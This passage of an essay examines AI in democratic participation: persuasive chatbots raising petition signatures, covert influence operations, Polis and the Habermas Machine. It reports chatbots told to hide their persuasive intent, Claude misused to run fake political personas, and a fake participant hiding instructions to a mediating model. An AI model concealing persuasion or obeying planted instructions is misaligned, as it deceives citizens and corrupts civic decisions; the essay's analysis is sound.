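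In the first study, in September 2025, people who talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who discussed a neutral subject with one. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The second study used newer models, new strategies and some different petitions, so it's hard to say which change produced the larger effect. The chatbots also increased donations to the groups behind the petitions, though by much less.

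The strategies that changed minds weren't especially good at getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The approach that increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the model choose from a set of techniques, such as asking people to plan when and how they would act or leading them from a small commitment to a larger one.

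The team found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in the first study and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The experiments are stronger evidence that opinion surveys predict action poorly than that the two effects are unrelated.

The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from real citizens who already did. Campaigners have always tried to get sympathisers to act, and a petition may represent the public better if more of them sign.

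This is still concerning for two reasons. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, whereas people know that a canvasser wants their support. And an official who sees only the total can't tell whether a cause has become more popular or its backers have paid for more conversations.

### How many people would have the conversation?

These experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot. Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get voters' attention. The total effect is roughly the share of voters reached multiplied by the average effect on each. If a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points but reaches only 2% of voters, overall opinion moves by 0.2 points. An equally good chatbot on the other side may cancel out much of that shift.

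Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 for a conversation, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. That could matter in a very close state, but the votes would be spread across the country.

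The team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. This comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the survey, while video advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. The experts the team consulted gave a median of 14% for the advertisements, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per vote. The team chose 1% because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, so the true cost of advertising could lie anywhere between $7 and $100 per vote.

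Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that this pattern is general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. A widely seen message of mediocre quality therefore usually has more total effect than a very persuasive one that few people see.

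By that logic, the companies behind popular AI assistants are more worrying than a campaign with its own chatbot, because they already have an audience. An assistant that reached half of all voters and shifted their opinions by one point would move overall opinion by 0.5 points, more than the campaign's chatbot in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. They describe this as a risk and didn't observe anyone doing it.

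Influencing a petition or consultation takes far fewer people than influencing an election. Chen's team paid as little as $2.64 per conversation with Meta users. At that price, if each conversation raised the chance of signing by 19.7 points, 1,000 extra signatures would take about 5,100 conversations and cost about $13,400. The same conversations would gain only about 250 votes in an election if they had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen's team assumed. Even if the real effect on signing were a tenth as large, 1,000 signatures would cost about $134,000, which many industry groups could afford. A legislature that normally hears from a dozen people on a bill would notice hearing from a thousand.

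### The case against panic

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a 2023 article, *Misinformation reloaded?*, that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, and Simon and Altay returned to the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that most people see little misinformation, and that much of it goes to a small group who look for it. That group already has plenty to choose from, so producing more doesn't mean that people will consume more. Propagandists also had little need for better fakes, since an old photograph with a false caption can work perfectly well.

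Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 elections. They reviewed 78 uses of AI in election campaigns that WIRED magazine had collected, and found that half weren't meant to deceive. Campaigners could have produced the deceptive content without AI at little extra cost.

These arguments are strong for deepfakes but weaker for conversations with chatbots. In the experiments, chatbots persuaded people who hadn't been looking for political content and who often disagreed at first, and they used mostly accurate claims. Scarce attention also protects voters, who can ignore a thousand posts, but leaves officials more exposed, because an agency has to deal with a thousand comments.

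Reports by AI companies give the sceptics some support. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, and rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Google reported in January 2025 that propagandists were using its Gemini models mainly for routine work such as drafting, translating and developing personas. These groups were producing more text, but neither company found that the extra text had won them a large audience.

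A case that Anthropic reported in 2025 came closer to a swarm. A commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing went viral, but the operators seem to have cared more about building lasting relationships, so virality is a poor measure of their success.

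Each company sees only what people do with its own models. An operation that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record with these companies, and the most skilful operations are the most likely to escape notice. The models in these reports are also much weaker than today's. The reports are reasonable evidence that early AI propaganda found few readers, but they can't rule out a successful campaign that nobody caught.

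### Worry as a problem of its own

The public is more worried than the sceptics. In a Pew Research Center survey shortly before the 2024 US election, 57% of adults were extremely or very concerned that people or organisations would use AI to create and spread fake or misleading information about the candidates and campaigns. In the same survey, 39% expected people to use AI in the campaign mostly for bad purposes, and 5% mostly for good ones.

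These questions are about what people would try to do with AI. Someone can be very concerned, and correctly expect fakes to appear, even if the fakes change no votes. The answers measure fear, which also depends on news coverage and on what people think of politicians and technology companies.

Fear of bots can still do damage. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some propagandists may welcome exposure, because the news that bots are everywhere spreads as much confusion as a successful deception. People can also dismiss a real opponent as a bot. Washington's legislators faced a similar problem when reports of false sign-ins cast doubt on everyone who had signed in.

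If readers stop trusting strangers online, they may turn to professional journalists, who can at least be held to account, or to celebrities, politicians and accounts with many followers. An ordinary citizen with something to say about a local clinic has no such standing, and would be among the first people readers stopped listening to.

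## Can AI help more citizens take part and be heard?

AI has helped governments take in the views of thousands of people at once, and in experiments it has helped small groups of strangers agree on a statement about a divisive issue. It's harder to find decisions that changed as a result. Most of the larger projects also rely on volunteers, who are often people officials already hear from.

### Taiwan and the hope of mass deliberation

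The best-known hopeful account is *Plurality*, a 2024 book by Audrey Tang, the economist Glen Weyl and a community of online contributors. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, from 2016 to 2024, and led work on two platforms for public participation, vTaiwan and Join, according to New America's *How Technology Can Reinvigorate Democracy*. In passages published in New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, Tang and Weyl call technology and democracy potential allies and say that large-scale digital democracy has barely begun. But on the book's website, they criticise the choice to invest in AI and cryptocurrencies at the expense of democratic principles.

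Their favourite example is vTaiwan's work on Uber. When the company arrived in Taiwan and taxi drivers protested, vTaiwan invited people to say how they felt about it and to look for points they shared. The government drew on the result when it wrote new rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues, and Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review that about 80% had led to government action. But officials didn't have to act, and vTaiwan mostly took up issues that a ministry was willing to discuss, so the figure is little guide to what happens when a government doesn't want to listen.

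Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes the more ambitious case in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* She holds that laws are legitimate only if equals have exchanged reasons about them. That kind of exchange stops working once a group grows past a limit somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, so almost everybody gets left out.

France tried to include more citizens in 2019 with its Great National Debate, after the Yellow Vest protests. It held about 10,000 local meetings and received 1.9 million contributions online, and Landemore estimates that 1.5% of the population took part. Retired people, men and supporters of President Macron were overrepresented, while the working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests mostly stayed away. The government's website let people post their views but not reply to anyone else's.

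Landemore considers two ways to help more citizens take part and be heard. One is a single huge online forum where software groups similar arguments so that participants can navigate them. The other is many assemblies of randomly selected citizens, with rotating membership. AI could translate, check facts, allocate speaking time and pass promising ideas from one assembly to the next.

Landemore accepts that not everyone can talk to everyone else. If France's 67 million people met in assemblies of 100 and changed groups every week, each person would need about 13,000 years to meet all the others. She suggests that 10% to 15% of the population might be enough, which is still at least 6.7 million people. In the abstract of the published version, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, she answers the title question with "a qualified yes."

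### Why citizens might have to do the reasoning themselves

Landemore rules out using AI to collect everyone's written opinions and assemble a policy platform from them. Such a system would give a very detailed picture of what people think, but nobody would have heard anyone else's reasons.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise much broader objections in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They argue first that using a language model can take away a reason for the losing side to accept a decision. Suppose a town votes 60 to 40 to close a school. The parents who lost can count the votes, which gives them a reason to accept the result even though they hate it. If a language model writes a "consensus" instead, they can't inspect how it got from their views to that text, and a second run might have produced a different one. Second, people who argue with each other sometimes change their minds because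 they have seen the matter from an opponent's side, which Lazar and Manuali think is valuable in its own right. An AI system that speaks for citizens can only work from what they believed beforehand.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue that citizens get power by organising through parties, unions and social movements. A union can call a strike if a minister ignores it, but ten thousand people who each typed an opinion into a website can't do much.

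These objections are strong against systems that predict what citizens would say, but much weaker against translation or software that helps people find each other's arguments. Lazar and Manuali themselves think that a shortage of facilitators matters less than voters' unwillingness to give up their time. For most people, the alternative to an AI-assisted discussion is a survey or nothing.

There is also some evidence that AI can help while leaving people to argue for themselves. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents speak. Neither side's policy views changed. This approach is close to the recommendation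 in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) that AI should make taking part easier without substituting a machine's judgement for people's choices.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, the software that vTaiwan used for Uber, works without an LLM. Participants write short statements and click agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents most abuse but also most argument. The votes form a matrix with a row for each person, a column for each statement, and 1, −1 or 0 in each cell. Polis reduces the columns to a few dimensions using singular value decomposition, a standard technique, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). People who voted alike appear near each other on a map, which the software divides into groups.

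The last step is to look for statements that every group supports. Christopher Small and colleagues, who described the method in 2021, score each statement by estimating the chance that a member of each group agrees with it, then multiplying those chances together. The estimate for each group is the number who agree plus one, divided by the number who voted plus two. These additions keep the estimate for a very small group from being exactly zero or one.

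Take an invented discussion among seven passengers and three taxi drivers, all of whom vote on both statements.

| Statement | Passengers who agree | Drivers who agree | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Uber operate without new rules | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 8/9 × 1/5 = 0.18 |
| Require insurance for every paid trip | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 60% | 5/9 × 3/5 = 0.33 |

An ordinary vote would favour the first statement. Polis ranks the second higher because most people in both groups support it.

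The method protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group. Disabled people spread across both groups get no special weight. Fake accounts can also gain this protection by posing as a minority. Suppose three fake accounts vote differently enough from everyone else on other matters that the software treats them as a third group. If they back the first statement and oppose the second, the scores become 0.14 and 0.07, which reverses the order. Manipulating a real discussion this way would take more fake accounts, but far fewer than winning a simple vote would.

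### Adding a language model

Polis counts votes on statements but doesn't analyse their text, so it can miss why people agree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see this as its main limit. LLMs can fill that gap. In 2023 Small and other colleagues tried Anthropic's Claude on several tasks in running Polis, and found it most promising for summarising results. They also tested whether it could predict how participants would vote on statements they hadn't seen. Such predictions could fill in missing votes, since nobody votes on everything, but a predicted vote is only a guess about a citizen and can look just like a real one in the final tally.

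AI summaries can distort or omit what citizens say. Lazar and Manuali cite a test in which LLMs summarizing public comments to a US agency often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They also cite evidence that models are good at picking out common points but bad at picking out rare, important ones. Those models are old now, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Still, any one-page summary of 10,000 comments has to leave out nearly all of them, and the person with an unusual problem is the easiest to leave out.

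Talk to the City, a tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, uses an LLM to extract the separate claims from each response. It then sorts similar claims into topics and subtopics, and readers can click on a claim to see the words it came from. Recursive Public, a project that grew out of vTaiwan, used Polis to gather views on AI policy and Talk to the City to map the arguments.

The links let a reader catch claims that the model invented or distorted, but not claims that it left out. To find those, someone has to read the original responses and check whether the report includes what each one said, which is slower and which few readers will do.

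### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has run the most thorough experiments on AI as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate.

A group of about five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software combines these predictions as votes in a simulated ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the group ranks again. Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election mattered more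 than any other part of the process.

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The margin was modest, and the mediators were only ordinary participants with brief training and the promise of a bonus. The comparison also didn't include the round of criticism and revision.

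The researchers also measured agreement as the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After most rounds, however, people said their view hadn't changed.

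Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't rise, so seeing other opinions wasn't enough on its own. But these people never talked to each other, so the study doesn't show whether the machine does better than a conversation. Groups also converged in a similar way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests the benefit may come from mediation of any kind.

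Minorities made up 29% of members in groups that started out divided. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so their criticisms changed the text, which is encouraging. However, participants' own positions shifted more often towards the majority.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again. Support for making asylum easier went from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. These sessions had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators.

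Critics have mostly attacked what the experiments left out. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants had no direct contact, and Palomo Hernández complains in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design reduces citizens to writing and rating opinions in private. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that nobody measured whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents. According to MINT Lab's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspected that people trusted the machine because it seemed objective, even though its designers had made choices that could affect the result. Volpe, whose criticism appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus.

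In response to the worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues argue that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. That's reasonable, but it makes the approval ratings harder to interpret. Lazar and Manuali suggest that such statements may be popular because they're vague. A simple test would be to ask each participant what the agreed statement requires the government to do, and see whether the answers match.

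These discussions also had no real stakes, so nobody had a reason to cheat. In a real dispute, one fake participant in a group of five would have a fifth of the votes and could hide instructions to the model in the opinion it submitted.

### When AI companies asked the public

Some of the first large trials of these methods were about AI itself. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, began running "alignment assemblies" to let the public help set goals for AI. In one, run with OpenAI, it asked about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI worried them most. This produced a ranked list of concerns, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any change that came from it. The work has continued as repeated surveys of people in dozens of countries.

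In the same year, with the project's help, Anthropic asked members of the public to draft a new "constitution," a list of principles used in training its models. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the adult population on age, sex, income and region, used Polis to propose principles and vote on them. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on the public constitution was as capable as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias in tests.

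That was a research model, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its products. It did add one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution without announcing another public vote. The exercise included only people in the United States, though people elsewhere also use Claude. The public's constitution also left out statements that divided the two groups in Polis, such as those on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Those may be the disagreements a company most needs to know about.

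In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design the process. One team, Generative Social Choice, had GPT-4 write a short list of statements to represent a whole population. Lazar and Manuali report that in a later test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. OpenAI also funded Recursive Public and a team that used a chatbot to ask people about their values.

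The grants produced prototypes and reports, and OpenAI then set up a small team to build on them. In August 2025 the company said it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and had changed some passages they disagreed with. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the grants and interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and suggested that better forms of participation might come from outside the tech industry.

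All three exercises recruited their participants, which kept out people who just wanted to push a result. Recruitment is a weaker protection now that an AI agent can fill in a paid survey. A company can also abandon such an exercise at any time, since no law requires it to hold one.

### Who turns up

Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told 1,850 people in Germany about a public discussion in which either humans or AI would do jobs such as moderating. Those who heard about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. The effect was smaller among people who thought AI benefits society and larger among those who saw it as risky.

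A consultation run by AI could therefore over-represent people who favour AI, which would be a problem if the subject were a new data centre. Few of the respondents had probably tried such a discussion, though, and their reluctance may fade with experience. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often preferred the AI-written statements, even though they knew an algorithm had written them.

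Some places have had a very good turnout. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, equal to about a tenth of the city's population, used Polis to discuss what their area should look like in 25 years. They cast more than a million votes on almost 4,000 ideas, and Google's Gemini helped to summarise them. More than 2,000 of the ideas were supported by at least 80% of those who voted on them. But the participants were anonymous volunteers, and it is easier to agree that a town needs more restaurants than to decide who pays for a road. With so many popular ideas, local leaders could also pick the ones they already liked.

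Random selection addresses the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, and it makes it harder for impostors to take part, since they can't join unless the organisers happen to invite them. But it takes far more of people's time. Snohomish County in Washington State brought together 40 randomly selected residents over three weekends in 2026 to discuss how the county should use AI. They approved 35 recommendations after more than 1,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Landemore's threshold would require a tenth of the county's roughly 800,000 residents to take part, which at 25 hours each would take about two million hours.

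AI can't shorten those hours much if citizens are to do their own thinking. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that any AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write, read and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but these aren't very accurate yet. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), specially trained models predicted which of two policies a person preferred with 70% to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When models deliberated in place of lawmakers, their statements covered a wider range of views than official party communications, but mainly for parties of the left and centre, so citizens on the right would have had less reason to use a proxy.

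### Who has to answer

Governments already use AI in public participation quite widely. A study by the OECD and a German foundation looked at 50 cases from 22 countries and found that AI was most often used to analyse contributions, answer questions through chatbots and translate (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation*, 2026). A collection of cases can show that these uses are possible, but not how often they change a decision. Weinberg argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well.

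The clearest example of a government acting on citizens' recommendations again comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers about scam advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. From the people who volunteered, it chose a group of about 450 that reflected the population, and they met online in small groups with help from AI. They supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share liability for losses. In July the legislature passed a law with similar requirements. The government already wanted to act against scams, so the citizens probably influenced the law's content more than whether it passed.

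Taiwan's Join platform gives citizens a firmer guarantee, because the responsible ministry has to respond to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures. The rule forces a response even when officials would prefer to ignore the subject, but it also gives campaigners a target. Getting 5,000 extra signatures would cost about $67,000 at the rate worked out earlier for chatbots that persuade people to sign petitions. The ministry can still say no, so the money would buy an official answer and some publicity.
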